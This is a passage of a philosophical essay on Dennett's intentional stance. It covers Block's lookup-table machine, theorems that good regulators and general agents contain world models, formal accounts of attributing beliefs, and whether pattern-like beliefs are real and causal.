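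Dennett would reject the argument's opening premise, since he doesn't think beliefs have to be separate things in the head. He holds that when we say what someone believes, we indirectly measure a very complicated set of dispositions as a whole, and that beliefs are real enough as long as those measurements predict well. But Ramsey and his colleagues' network only modestly supports his view. Although it labels sentences as true or false, it has no desires and takes no actions, so it has very little of the pattern that he thinks belief consists in.

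### Where the sharp edges come from

If the states inside us blend into one another, we need to explain why beliefs seem so definite. Dennett and the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, both thought language was responsible. Churchland compared a spoken statement to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. A shadow, which is a familiar kind of projection, can have a crisp outline while leaving out most of the object's shape, and quite different objects can cast the same shadow.

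Suppose someone asks a man whether his sister is reliable, and he says yes. He would trust her with his children but not with a deadline, and he has never thought about whether she would repay a loan. Anyone who hears his one-word answer may imagine a single belief behind it.

Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, proposed that speaking also gives people a new kind of state, which he called an opinion. Once we have sentences, we have to decide what to do with them, and we can sort them into true and false. An opinion is a bet on the truth of a sentence, which only creatures with language can make. Other animals have beliefs, but he expected those to work differently and to be less precise.

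Dennett used this to answer the argument from systematicity. He thought systematicity was a product of language and not a feature of all thinking. Many animals seem to think that a lion wants to eat them, but Dennett saw no reason to suppose that they could also think that they want to eat the lion. This is a fair challenge to the claim that every thinker can rearrange its thoughts freely, though an animal might be capable of a thought it never has a use for. Griffin the parrot's success with the four cups is a problem for Dennett's view, because it suggests that at least one animal can combine "or" and "not" without being given a sentence to judge.

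### Only the wiring?

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could explain systematicity only if it had structured symbols, and that such a network would be just one way to build a language of thought, as transistors are one way to build a computer. If brains are networks of this kind, that is a fact about their wiring and leaves Fodor's account of thinking untouched. Ramsey and his co-authors allowed for this by limiting their argument to networks meant as accounts of thinking itself.

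The dilemma also applies to their own network. The network could not represent who did what to whom, and the experimenters had already divided each input into an animal and a feature, much as a sentence has a subject and a predicate. Dennett listed such "all-too-sentential" inputs among his reservations about networks of this kind.

But Dennett denied that a network must merely carry out a program written in inner sentences. If it did, you could ignore its units and learn everything from the program except how fast it would run. He thought many networks were different. You can disable a unit that is always active for dogs, and so looks like the symbol for dogs, and the network will still recognise dogs almost as well. But if you keep only the units that seem to have a meaning, it will stop working. Dennett gave no figures for this, and a defender of Fodor could point out that computers also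 survive damage if they store spare copies. A stronger test would be whether you could use a program of inner sentences to predict the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

Dennett accepted that some human thinking, including arithmetic and logic, needs symbols. In his view these are recent inventions, like writing and maps, that run on much older machinery. Critics replied that a child couldn't learn a language without already having symbols. Dennett answered that the two could develop together, since a little language would allow some use of symbols, which would then allow more language. If he is right, Fodor's account might fit someone checking a proof better than the same person picking up an umbrella.

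## How much inner structure does predictability require?

Dennett's shopper found the milk because many small processes, none of them a belief, each steered her in roughly the right direction. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine with much less going on inside it.

In Ned Block's thought experiment, programmers give a machine a list of every typed conversation, up to a certain length, in which one of the two parties replies sensibly throughout. When you type an opening remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. When you answer, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. If it says it prefers Rome to Paris, you can predict that it will give a reason when you ask for one, and that it won't recommend Paris for your honeymoon two minutes later. Yet it never works anything out.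 Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers was the programmers'.

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a whole body of this kind in *Sense and Content* (1983). It looks human but has no brain. A computer on Mars receives signals from the body's senses by radio and sends back instructions to its muscles. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do next after any given history of stimulation. The body ducks when you throw a brick at it and goes to the fridge when it needs milk, so the intentional stance works on it as well as on your neighbour. Peacocke took the example to show that behaving like a believer is not enough for having beliefs.

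Peacocke's case is troubling because a list controls the body, not because of the distance to Mars. In his story "Where Am I?" (1978), Dennett imagined that surgeons had moved his brain to a vat in Houston and connected it to his body by radio. Most readers accept that the man in the story still has beliefs, and wonder only where he is.

### How long would the list be?

Suppose people use 10,000 different words and a conversation lasts for 100 words, which is less than a minute of talk. The number of possible strings of words is:

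10,000<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>400</sup>

The observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, so the programmers could leave them out. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10<sup>100</sup> conversations would remain. The programmers could save more space by storing a single reply to each thing you might say, as in Block's later version, where the machine always answers as one programmer's Aunt Bubbles would. If you type half the words, the list then needs about 10<sup>50</sup> entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A conversation twice as long would again need about 10<sup>100</sup>.

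Much smaller lists do exist. Chess programs can consult tables that cover all positions with seven pieces or fewer, of which there are more than 400 trillion. From the intentional stance, you would predict that a program with such a table will win every winnable endgame the table covers. It does, even though it mostly just looks up the answer. So a list can produce perfectly rational behaviour when the task is narrow enough.

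Dennett's answer to cases like Block's and Peacocke's is that no list could cover the whole range of things people do, again because of combinatorial explosion. In a passage Bennett quotes, Dennett wrote that "nothing without a great deal of structural and processing complexity" could be an intentional system of any interest. A brain with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons has to reuse its parts to work out replies, though those parts need not be inner sentences.

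### The thermostat that knew about Winnipeg

In *True Believers*, Dennett tried to show how versatile behaviour constrains what is inside a system by improving a thermostat one part at a time. He began by granting it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even this is too generous, because a thermostat has no idea what heat or a boiler is. The most we can say is that it believes something is too F, for some property F, and that doing some action K will help. Its state is about your boiler only because it is wired to your boiler. If an engineer connected the same mechanism to a float and a valve, it would control the water in a tank, and with other connections it could control the speed of a train.

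Dennett then gave the thermostat more sources of information: an eye that could recognise people huddled up and shivering, an ear so that they could tell it how cold they were, and enough geography to conclude that it was probably somewhere cold if it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December. He also had it choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

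Each addition requires more machinery and gives the machinery more to do. The state we call "it's cold in here" can now result from a shiver, a complaint or the date, and can lead to an order for oil or an inspection of the door. You could no longer connect the device to a train and expect it to work, because shivering passengers are not a sign that the train is too slow. As the additions accumulate, fewer environments suit the device, and Dennett thought its states would eventually be "practically (but never in principle)" limited to one kind of environment.

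He compared this to code-breaking, an analogy he took from the computer scientist John McCarthy. If you intercept the message XQZ, and each letter stands for another, it could mean CAT or DOG, but a whole page in the same code will almost certainly make sense in only one way.

People are at the far end of the scale. Dennett borrowed the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical make-up. Someone could swap you with your double there without your noticing, but only if the planet matched Earth down to the scuff marks on your neighbour's shoes, whereas you could move a simple thermostat almost anywhere. Dennett concluded that his test for belief severely limits what a believer can be like inside, even though the test mentions only prediction.

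The enriched thermostat explains well why a complicated system's states are about one thing rather than another, but it does less to rule out Peacocke's body as a believer. The list on Mars specifies what a human being would do in human surroundings, so it too fits only one kind of environment, and nobody could use it to run a train. The enriched thermostat therefore doesn't show that a believer can't be controlled by a list, and Dennett has to rely on the list's size to show that.

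### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block anticipated the complaint about size and replied that his machine only had to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Dennett makes the same kind of claim when he writes that all there is to being a believer is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. His claim is false if something could be predictable in this way without having beliefs, even if no such thing will ever exist.

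If no forger could ever make a perfect copy of a banknote, a note's appearance would be conclusive evidence that it was genuine. But the note would still be genuine because the central bank issued it, and a perfect copy formed by chance would be worthless. If belief is like this, the size of Block's list is no defence of the view that the right behaviour is enough for belief. An umbrella, on the other hand, is anything that keeps the rain off you in the right way, whatever its history or materials. If belief is more like being an umbrella, Block's machine would have beliefs, or at least as many as something limited to typing could have.

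Dennett could accept that it would. Our intuition that it wouldn't is not very trustworthy, since we probably picture something the size of a filing cabinet, when the real list would not fit into the universe. But in his 1988 replies to critics, in a passage Bennett also quotes, Dennett considered what happens when scientists confirm a much too simple mechanical explanation of something an animal does. He wrote that "this really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account". That is hard to reconcile with calling a system intentional "whatever its innards".

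He may have meant only that a simple mechanism's behavior will eventually show how simple it is. A monkey that gives its alarm call whenever it sees spots will also call at a spotted blanket, and then the intentional stance will predict it badly. But the behavior of Block's machine never shows this during the conversation, because its programmers have allowed for everything you might type.

Dennett's definition is therefore still open to Block's objection, even though Block's machine could not be built in practice. That impossibility does support a different claim, that anything we actually meet that is as predictable as a person will use reusable parts to work out what to do. This claim matters more for explaining why the stance works on people, and Block gives no reason to doubt it. The design explanation also applies to his machine, which replies sensibly because intelligent people chose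 its replies.

### Behaviour that no single mechanism unifies

Bennett thought that Dennett went wrong earlier, when he agreed to treat the simple thermostat as a believer. A chemical explanation of what an animal does is usually deeper and more exact than one in terms of what it wants, so we need a reason to prefer the explanation by wants. Dennett sometimes wrote as if we needed no reason, and sometimes as if our ignorance of the chemistry were reason enough. Bennett's reason is the unity condition, which the lectern failed. It requires explanations in terms of beliefs and desires to group together episodes that a mechanical explanation would treat separately.

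A sea creature might get food by waving its tentacles and bringing them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of input always produces one kind of movement, and once you know that, attributing desires to the creature explains nothing more. A fox, by contrast, digs for worms, stalks rabbits and raids dustbins, and the only thing the situations in which it acts have in common is the chance of getting food.

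Bennett had to allow for mistakes, since an animal that eats flies may snap at a bit of bark blowing past. So he included situations that seem to the animal like ones where it really could get food. The bark qualifies because it is about the size and shape of a fly.

The same method can help to decide what an animal wants. Suppose a monkey's call sends its companions up a tree. It may want them to climb, or it may want them to believe that there is a leopard nearby. If it calls only when climbing would be useful, we have no reason to mention their beliefs. But suppose the best response to a leopard is sometimes to climb, sometimes to hide and sometimes to keep still, and the monkey calls in all these situations. Then the only thing its calls have in common is that each would lead the others to act appropriately if a leopard were nearby.

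The condition is stricter than Dennett's test, and it excludes the thermostat and the sea creature for a good reason, but it does not exclude Block's machine. The machine produces everything it types by looking up the next line, so this mechanism doesn't distinguish its remarks about Rome from its remarks about football. To group the remarks about Rome together, you have to mention something like a preference for Rome. Bennett would probably not mind counting the machine, since he thought that what matters is how a creature relates to its actual surroundings and would relate to other possible ones. Anyone who wants to exclude the machine has to add a requirement about its internal structure.

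### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that anything that behaves well enough must contain a model of its surroundings. The best-known early attempt is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem concerns the simplest of the regulators that keep the outcome as predictable as possible. Such a regulator must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, meaning a simplified copy that may merge some of its states. The proof assumes that the regulator knows exactly what state the system is in.

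For example, an air conditioner might always keep a shop at 20 degrees by heating it on cold days, cooling it on hot days and doing nothing on mild days. The temperature inside is then completely predictable. Each kind of weather corresponds to one response, and in this sense the air conditioner is a model of the weather.

The theorem establishes much less than the title claims. Suppose another air conditioner tosses a coin on mild days and, depending on the result, either does nothing or runs its heating and cooling against each other. The shop stays at 20 degrees, but the machine's response no longer depends only on the weather. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore shows only that some good regulators are models.

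Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, raise a more damaging objection: a regulator could pass Conant and Ashby's test by doing the same thing whatever happens. If a wine cellar stays at 12 degrees as long as nobody opens the vent, the best controller keeps the vent shut in all weather. That controller would count as a model of the weather even though it never responds to it.

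### Reading a world off an agent's choices

Richens and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, proved a theorem of their own that avoids this problem. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the chances of what happens next never change.
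- The agent has at least two possible actions, can see which state the world is in, and does not choose at random.
- It can pursue any goal that consists of up to *n* steps in order, or of a choice between such sequences. The number *n* is the depth of the goal.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. The number *δ* is its failure rate.

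From such an agent's choices alone, you can estimate the chance *P* that a given action in a given state will lead to another given state. Your estimate will be wrong by no more than:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

You make the estimate by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. You ask it to push the door ten times, aiming for either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. Its first move commits it to one of these goals. If *r* is 6, it should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance of success. If *r* is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. When a perfect robot switches goals between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7, you can work out from its choices alone that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time.

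The formula gives these limits for the same door:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error in the estimate of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 0.06 |

So even an agent that often fails reveals a lot about its world if its goals are long enough. But it need not know much about rare events. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, the limit on the error for an agent with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10% would be 0.005, about five times the true probability.

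The formula also gives no useful limit when *n* is 1, because *n* − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can be perfect without revealing any such probability, so a better method would not solve the problem. For example, a robot that must get through one of two doors on its next move has to know which door is more likely to open, but it will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

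They also tested the method on a simulated agent in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke the theorem's assumptions, since it failed completely at some goals of every depth. Yet the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the formula suggests.

### What the theorem leaves open

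*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always do at least half as well as the best agent, but you would learn nothing from its choices.

He also extended it to agents that can't see the whole of their world, and it holds even for an agent that can see nothing. Cifuentes explains that such an agent only has to decide at the start which of the two goals is more likely to come true. It can then wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, without ever knowing whether it has succeeded. If its goals concerned only what it could observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities.

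An agent can choose well among the goals used in the theorem's proof only if it has information about probabilities. But animals and people rarely have goals like making a door open at most seven times out of ten. Richens and his co-authors think that many other sets of tasks would reveal just as much, which is plausible, but they haven't proved that ordinary human goals do.

The theorem treats an agent as a rule that assigns an action to every combination of goal and history. Such a rule could be a list, so something built like Block's machine would meet the theorem's conditions if its list were good enough, and you could recover a model of its world from the list. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model is encoded in what the agent would do, not that the agent plans with it.

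The result still bears on an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that robots could act intelligently by reacting to the world directly, without first building a model of it. If the theorem applies to a robot of this kind, its designers must either give it information about how its world works or let it learn that information, but they don't need to give it a separate map.

### Beliefs for heaters and doorstops

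Virgo and colleagues also tried to repair Conant and Ashby's claim, but they changed what it means to have a model. In their version, a system has a model if an observer can consistently interpret it as having one. They assume that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random. The observer chooses a set of good states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 21 degrees. A good regulator keeps the state within that set forever, from at least some starting points.

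Suppose a heater has a single switch. While the switch is on, the room warms by a degree a minute, and while it is off, the room cools by a degree a minute. A sensor turns the switch off at 21 degrees and on at 19. If the room starts at 20, these are the only combinations that ever occur:

| Switch | Possible temperatures | Attributed belief |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 or 20 | "It is 19 or 20 degrees" |
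| Off | 20 or 21 | "It is 20 or 21 degrees" |

The attributed beliefs also change as they should. If the heater "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, warms it by one degree and then gets a signal from the sensor, it ought to conclude that the room has reached 21. Its switch turns off, and the belief attributed to it becomes "20 or 21", which is correct but less precise than it could be. Virgo and his co-authors allow this because a person might also forget details that no longer matter.

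They proved that something is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is being met. The proof doesn't require the system to see all of its surroundings. It also applies to an animal that regulates its own body temperature, and even then the model is of the animal's surroundings.

By this standard even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so it always "believes" that the door is in one of the positions it is supposed to be in. Virgo and his co-authors call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose success depends on changing beliefs with every clue and witness. For the same reason they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model.

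The theorem is therefore far more general than the one by Richens and his co-authors, but it establishes less about what is inside any particular system. The observer worked out the possible temperatures from how the heater and the room behave together, and nothing in the heater stores a temperature. Virgo and his co-authors agree that such a model comes partly from the observer but add, following Dennett, that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

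### Any behaviour can look rational

A third group of results don't depend on a system's internal structure. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system only by its inputs and outputs. An observer imagines a world the system might believe it is in, and an event that would count as success. If no other behaviour would make success more likely in that world, the observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

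Every system has at least one interpretation under which no other behaviour would be better. For example, in an imagined world where success is certain whatever anyone does, all behaviour is equally good. A stricter condition would require the system's behaviour to be the only one that is best in the imagined world. But every system that doesn't behave randomly meets this condition too, because you can attribute to it the belief that doing anything else would end all hope of success. Dennett's lectern is an example.

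McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) conclude in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that observers may be unable, even in principle, to tell agents from other things by behaviour alone. This is too pessimistic if observers can also ask how much an interpretation helps them, as Dennett and Bennett do. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank interpretations, and suspect that a way to do so would involve a system's limited resources.

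Their results also show how beliefs and goals mix when you infer them from behaviour. Suppose you post an urgent letter that has a 90% chance of arriving. You can't find out whether it has, so you telephone as well. The call matters only if the letter was lost, so you act as you would if you were sure it was lost. Someone who inferred your beliefs from this call alone might conclude that you expect letters to get lost. In the formal version, the observer can always update the beliefs attributed to the system using a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, but must also assume at each step that the system has not yet succeeded.

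This updating can fail when a system has a poor memory. For example, a driver may need to take the second of two identical turnings but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he takes the wrong road, and if he never turns, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each, which gets him home a quarter of the time. In a similar case, McGregor and his co-authors found that no attributed beliefs would update in the usual way. A limit in the machinery thus affects which interpretations are available, as Simon's overloaded bridge would lead us to expect.

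### When does a system use what it contains?

A forester can tell from a tree's rings which years were dry, but the tree doesn't use that information. Similarly, an observer may recover facts about the world from an agent's choices, or from a heater's switch, even if those facts play no separate role in producing the behavior. The theorems are about this recoverable information, whereas Fodor's argument requires states that the system uses because of what they stand for.

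Dennett thought that an internal feature could be a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. The philosopher William Ramsey, who helped to build the network that learned about dogs, thought this kind of role was too easy to have. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he proposed the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a state a representation to explain what the state does by standing for something, beyond being a link in a chain of causes.

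Ramsey's example of a state that fails the test is the firing pin of a gun. It moves whenever someone pulls the trigger, and its movement fires the cartridge. Saying that it represents the pulled trigger would add nothing to your understanding of the gun. He thought that theorists had so far described many supposed representations in the brain, such as cells that respond reliably to one kind of stimulus, as doing no more than the firing pin does. States that work as parts of a map or a model pass his test more easily, as do the inputs and outputs of a calculation. The table shows the results of the test for several cases.

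| System | What an observer can recover | Does the system use it as a representation? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | Which years were dry | No, the rings play no part in tracking the weather |
| Heater with one switch | The range of possible temperatures | No, the switch only starts and stops the heat |
| Bimetal thermostat with a digital display | The temperature, from the number stored for the display | No, that number has no effect on the boiler |
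| Chip thermostat | The temperature at the last reading | Yes, the chip compares it with the set point |
| Block's machine | Which city it "prefers" | No, it only matches strings of words |

The chip is the most debatable case, because a critic could regard the stored number as a more elaborate firing pin. The temperature causes the number, and the number causes the boiler to start. But the chip also finds the difference between 17 and 20, and we can't explain why this keeps the room warm unless both numbers stand for temperatures. Block's machine has slightly more inner structure than the table suggests, because it has to keep a record of the conversation so far and use it to find the next line. It could therefore represent what you have typed, though it never uses anything to stand for Rome.

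How a system responds to new information can show whether it uses a model. Suppose two robots deliver parcels in a building with 100 rooms and 50 doors. One plans its routes from a stored map. The other looks up its next move in a list with an entry for each combination of current room and destination, 9,900 in all. An observer could recover the same map from either robot. Now someone tells them that a door is locked. The first robot changes one mark on its map, and all its later routes avoid the door. The second will avoid the door only after someone rewrites every entry that led through it.

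The programmers could give the second robot a separate list for each combination of locked and open doors, but there are 2<sup>50</sup> combinations, so the robot would need about 10<sup>19</sup> entries for this one building. A person who hears that a door is locked can usually find another way round at once, and adjusts just as readily to closed roads, cancelled trains and friends who have moved house.

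## If beliefs are patterns, are they real, and do they cause anything?

The two delivery robots behave alike until somebody locks a door. Until then, you could describe both as believing that the quickest way to room 12 is through the kitchen, although only one of them has a map. If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, both robots have this one, but if a belief has to be something inside the believer, at most one of them does.

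Dennett complained in *Real Patterns* that philosophers usually allow only that beliefs exist, as viruses do, or that they don't, like banshees. He thought there was room for something in between, and compared beliefs to centres of gravity.

### Like a centre of gravity

Suppose a light rod 80 cm long has a 3 kg weight at one end and a 1 kg weight at the other. It will balance on your finger 20 cm from the heavier weight, because 3 × 20 = 1 × 60. That point is its centre of gravity. You can use it to predict when the rod will tip off the edge of a table, but you couldn't find it by cutting the rod open. A ring's centre of gravity is in the empty space in the middle.

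Two critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions. He wrote that it is strictly false to say the attraction between the Earth and the Moon involves two points, although this is close enough for many calculations. Dennett wouldn't want to say the same about beliefs, because he claims that the intentional stance reveals a pattern that is really there. Fred Dretske thought centres of gravity were real. Dennett joked that the two criticisms cancelled out. Smith's example isn't the best test, though, because the balance point of the rod is exact as long as gravity is equally strong all along it. A centre of gravity therefore need not be an approximation.

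Dennett thought we call centres of gravity real because they help us describe real forces, and that beliefs deserve the same treatment because they help us predict people. He contrasted centres of gravity with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use. Comparing beliefs to centres of gravity is generous to beliefs in one way, because anyone who knows the weights and positions of an object's parts can calculate its centre of gravity, but nobody can yet calculate what a person believes from the state of her neurons.

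### Five explanations of the same success

Dennett compared his own view with those of four other philosophers. The table gives his account of each.

| Philosopher | Why we can predict people from their beliefs | Are beliefs real? |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | An orderly process in the brain produces the behaviour, and noise partly hides it | Yes, as things in the head |
| Donald Davidson | Statements about beliefs measure people's dispositions, much as a thermometer measures heat | Yes, and different ways of measuring them describe the same facts |
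| Dennett | People's dispositions contain a pattern that the intentional stance picks out | Yes, mildly, though more than one pattern may be there |
| Richard Rorty | The success may only be something that people who share the practice agree to see | No more than our shared way of talking makes them |
| Paul Churchland | Everyday psychology is a very good theory, but neuroscience will find a better one | No |

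Dennett had to guess how Rorty would explain the success, and objected that we sometimes succeed because a description is accurate. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with a chart of the coast than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are. Astrologers also agree about the patterns they see, but Dennett remarked that people get rich by selling those patterns, never by betting on them. His answer is good for predictions that a camera could check, such as whether a woman will go to the fridge or the shop, but weaker for much of what we say about people's deeper motives, which we can often check only by whether other people agree.

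Churchland accepted that everyday psychology predicts behaviour, and called it a marvellous intellectual achievement, but he expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better that we would stop thinking beliefs exist. Dennett agreed that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict more than the intentional stance does. But if it took years to work out from that description whether your friend wanted lunch, you would keep using the intentional stance. A better theory would not automatically make beliefs unreal either, because a pattern that passes Dennett's test is still there after somebody finds a shorter description. Churchland needs a stricter test, under which a pattern can stop counting as real when someone finds a better one.

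### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett's disagreement with Davidson is harder to see, since both thought that beliefs were patterns in people's dispositions. To show it, Dennett imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who each work out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations are similar overall but differ in places, and both predict her actions well. Then Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

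Dennett gave no figures, but suppose each of them has made 1,000 predictions about her:

| | Brown right | Brown wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jones right | 880 | 40 |
| Jones wrong | 40 | 40 |

Each has been right 920 times. When they disagreed, each was right half the time, and we can suppose that nothing about those cases would have helped either of them do better. If Ella does kill herself, Brown will be right and Jones will treat his own mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted that she would order the steak and not the lobster. Dennett thought Jones's excuse was no worse than Brown's. Her death matters far more than her dinner order, but it is still only one prediction out of a thousand.

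In the last moments before the act, the evidence would favour Brown. Dennett answered that Jones and Brown could have used such details earlier only by leaving the intentional stance and studying Ella's machinery. He also denied that an interpreter can explain away anything. If Jones had to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then invent a reason for that mistake, we should reject his interpretation.

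The example is most convincing if Ella acts suddenly. If she has spent a month giving away her possessions and writing to her friends, Jones has to treat many connected actions as noise, and his description of her becomes much longer than Brown's. So the two interpretations can remain equally good only if the act they disagree about is fairly isolated from the rest of her life, and a decision of this kind often isn't. Less dramatic disagreements, such as whether she is proud or shy, may last much longer.

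Davidson accepted that two interpretations of a person could both be correct, but didn't find this alarming. He compared them to two scales for temperature. Water freezes at 0° Celsius and 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real, because you can convert one reading into the other:

°F = 1.8 × °C + 32

No such formula would turn Jones's prediction into Brown's. Jones and Brown expect different things to happen, and they disagree about which of Ella's actions show her character and which are noise. Dennett concluded that there could be two equally real patterns in her behaviour, with no further fact about which of them gave her real beliefs. Which one you used would depend on what you needed it for. This makes Dennett less of a realist than Davidson, as the philosopher John Haugeland had pointed out, although Dennett saw nothing in Davidson's position that would stop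 Davidson from agreeing about Ella.

Observers can disagree in a similar way even when they make all the same predictions. An old car's mileometer has five digits, so after 99,999 it shows 00,000. You could call it a device that counts miles and makes a mistake every 100,000, or one that counts miles since the last multiple of 100,000 and never makes a mistake. Dennett described two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and he thought there was no answer to who was right. For the mileometer there probably is an answer, because its makers wanted it to tell drivers how far the car had gone. For Ella, we would have to ask what evolution and learning had shaped her to do, and the answer may be too vague to decide between Brown and Jones.

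If Fodor were right, evidence from Ella's brain could settle the disagreement between Brown and Jones. Suppose she had an inner sentence that meant "I want to die", and it had guided what she did for weeks. Brown would then have been right about what she wanted, even if he had predicted her behavior no better than Jones had. Dennett accepted this, and claimed only that the disagreement could last if Fodor's explanation was wrong. Researchers would need to show that the sentence affected what she did, unlike the numbers behind the display on the bimetal thermostat. They would also have to find out what it meant, and two translations might fit the evidence equally well, as the two interpretations of Ella do. But they would have far more evidence than Brown and Jones had, including which other inner sentences it combined with. If they found only many small processes pushing her toward different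 actions, there might be nothing more to know about what she wanted.

### Can a pattern cause behaviour?

Anna stays at home because she believes the match is off. If having that belief is just being likely to stay at home, lend her brother the car and so on, then citing it seems to explain very little. It is like the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, that opium sends people to sleep because it has a power to make them sleep. Similarly, in Dennett's frames, the printer makes the next dot black, not the bars.

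Even if the belief is something more than the behaviour, it may not cause the behaviour. Nerve signals make Anna sit down again and take off her shoes. If those signals are enough to produce each movement, her belief seems to have nothing left to cause.

Some early readers thought Dennett was happy to conclude that beliefs have no effects. He replied that their idea of causation was too narrow, taken from a few examples in physics and chemistry. His counterexample was a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that they can eat for nothing. Changing what the sign means to the people who see it would affect the size of the crowd far more than changing the colour of the letters.

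Dennett thought that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. Prediction alone doesn't show that. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Dennett avoids this problem by requiring that you could change one thing and see whether the other changes.

His own example doesn't quite do this for belief, because changing the sign changes what people see as well as what they believe. A better experiment would be to leave the sign up but tell half the passers-by that the offer ended yesterday. You could also take the sign down and let people hear about the lunch from a friend. If the crowd shrank in the first case and grew in the second, the belief would be what the successful invitations had in common. Most of us are confident this would happen, since shopkeepers and advertisers depend on such effects. That result would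 answer the charge that beliefs make no difference, but it wouldn't explain how they make a difference when neurons already produce the behavior.

Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, a chapter of the 2026 collection *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature*, compares this kind of case with the pressure of a gas. If you heat a sealed can from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure inside rises by about 10%. The molecules must move differently, but countless other arrangements of them at 330 kelvin would have produced the same pressure, so the rise in temperature is the difference that explains the rise in pressure. Ladyman adds that large things act through their parts, so the temperature isn't a separate force pushing the molecules.

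The same reasoning applies to Anna. She would still have stayed at home if slightly different neurons had fired, as long as she believed the match was off, but she would have gone if she had believed it was on. You could learn from a list of the neurons that fired how she came to sit down, but not which changes would have made her go.

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a more cautious proposal in *Program Explanation* (1990). Suppose someone boils water in a sealed glass flask, and the flask cracks. One molecule may have struck the glass hard enough to break the first bond, but if it had missed, another would probably have done the same, because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit thought that only the molecule strictly produced the crack, while the temperature made it almost certain that some molecule would. They compared the temperature to a computer program, which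 ensures that suitable electrical events occur without being one of them. In the same way, Anna's belief would ensure that some brain process or other kept her at home.

Their account explains why mentioning the belief is informative, and it removes the competition between beliefs and neurons. They also concede part of the objection, since they hold that beliefs are relevant to what people do but do not strictly produce it. Dennett wanted to say more than that. Someone who thinks, like Ladyman, that causing something means making a difference to it will see no reason for the concession.

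Both replies require a belief to be a condition that exists before the action it explains, just as the water was hot before the flask cracked. If Anna's belief were only a record of what she did that day, it would include her staying at home and so couldn't have made that likely. It has to be a condition she was already in, one that would also have shown in her behaviour if her brother had telephoned. Dennett did think of beliefs this way, as part of what the brain and body are disposed to do. The gliders in the Game of Life are therefore poor models for beliefs. As Ladyman points out, the real mechanism is hidden in the computer that runs the game, and gliders don't really cause anything on the grid.

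### Stricter tests for real patterns

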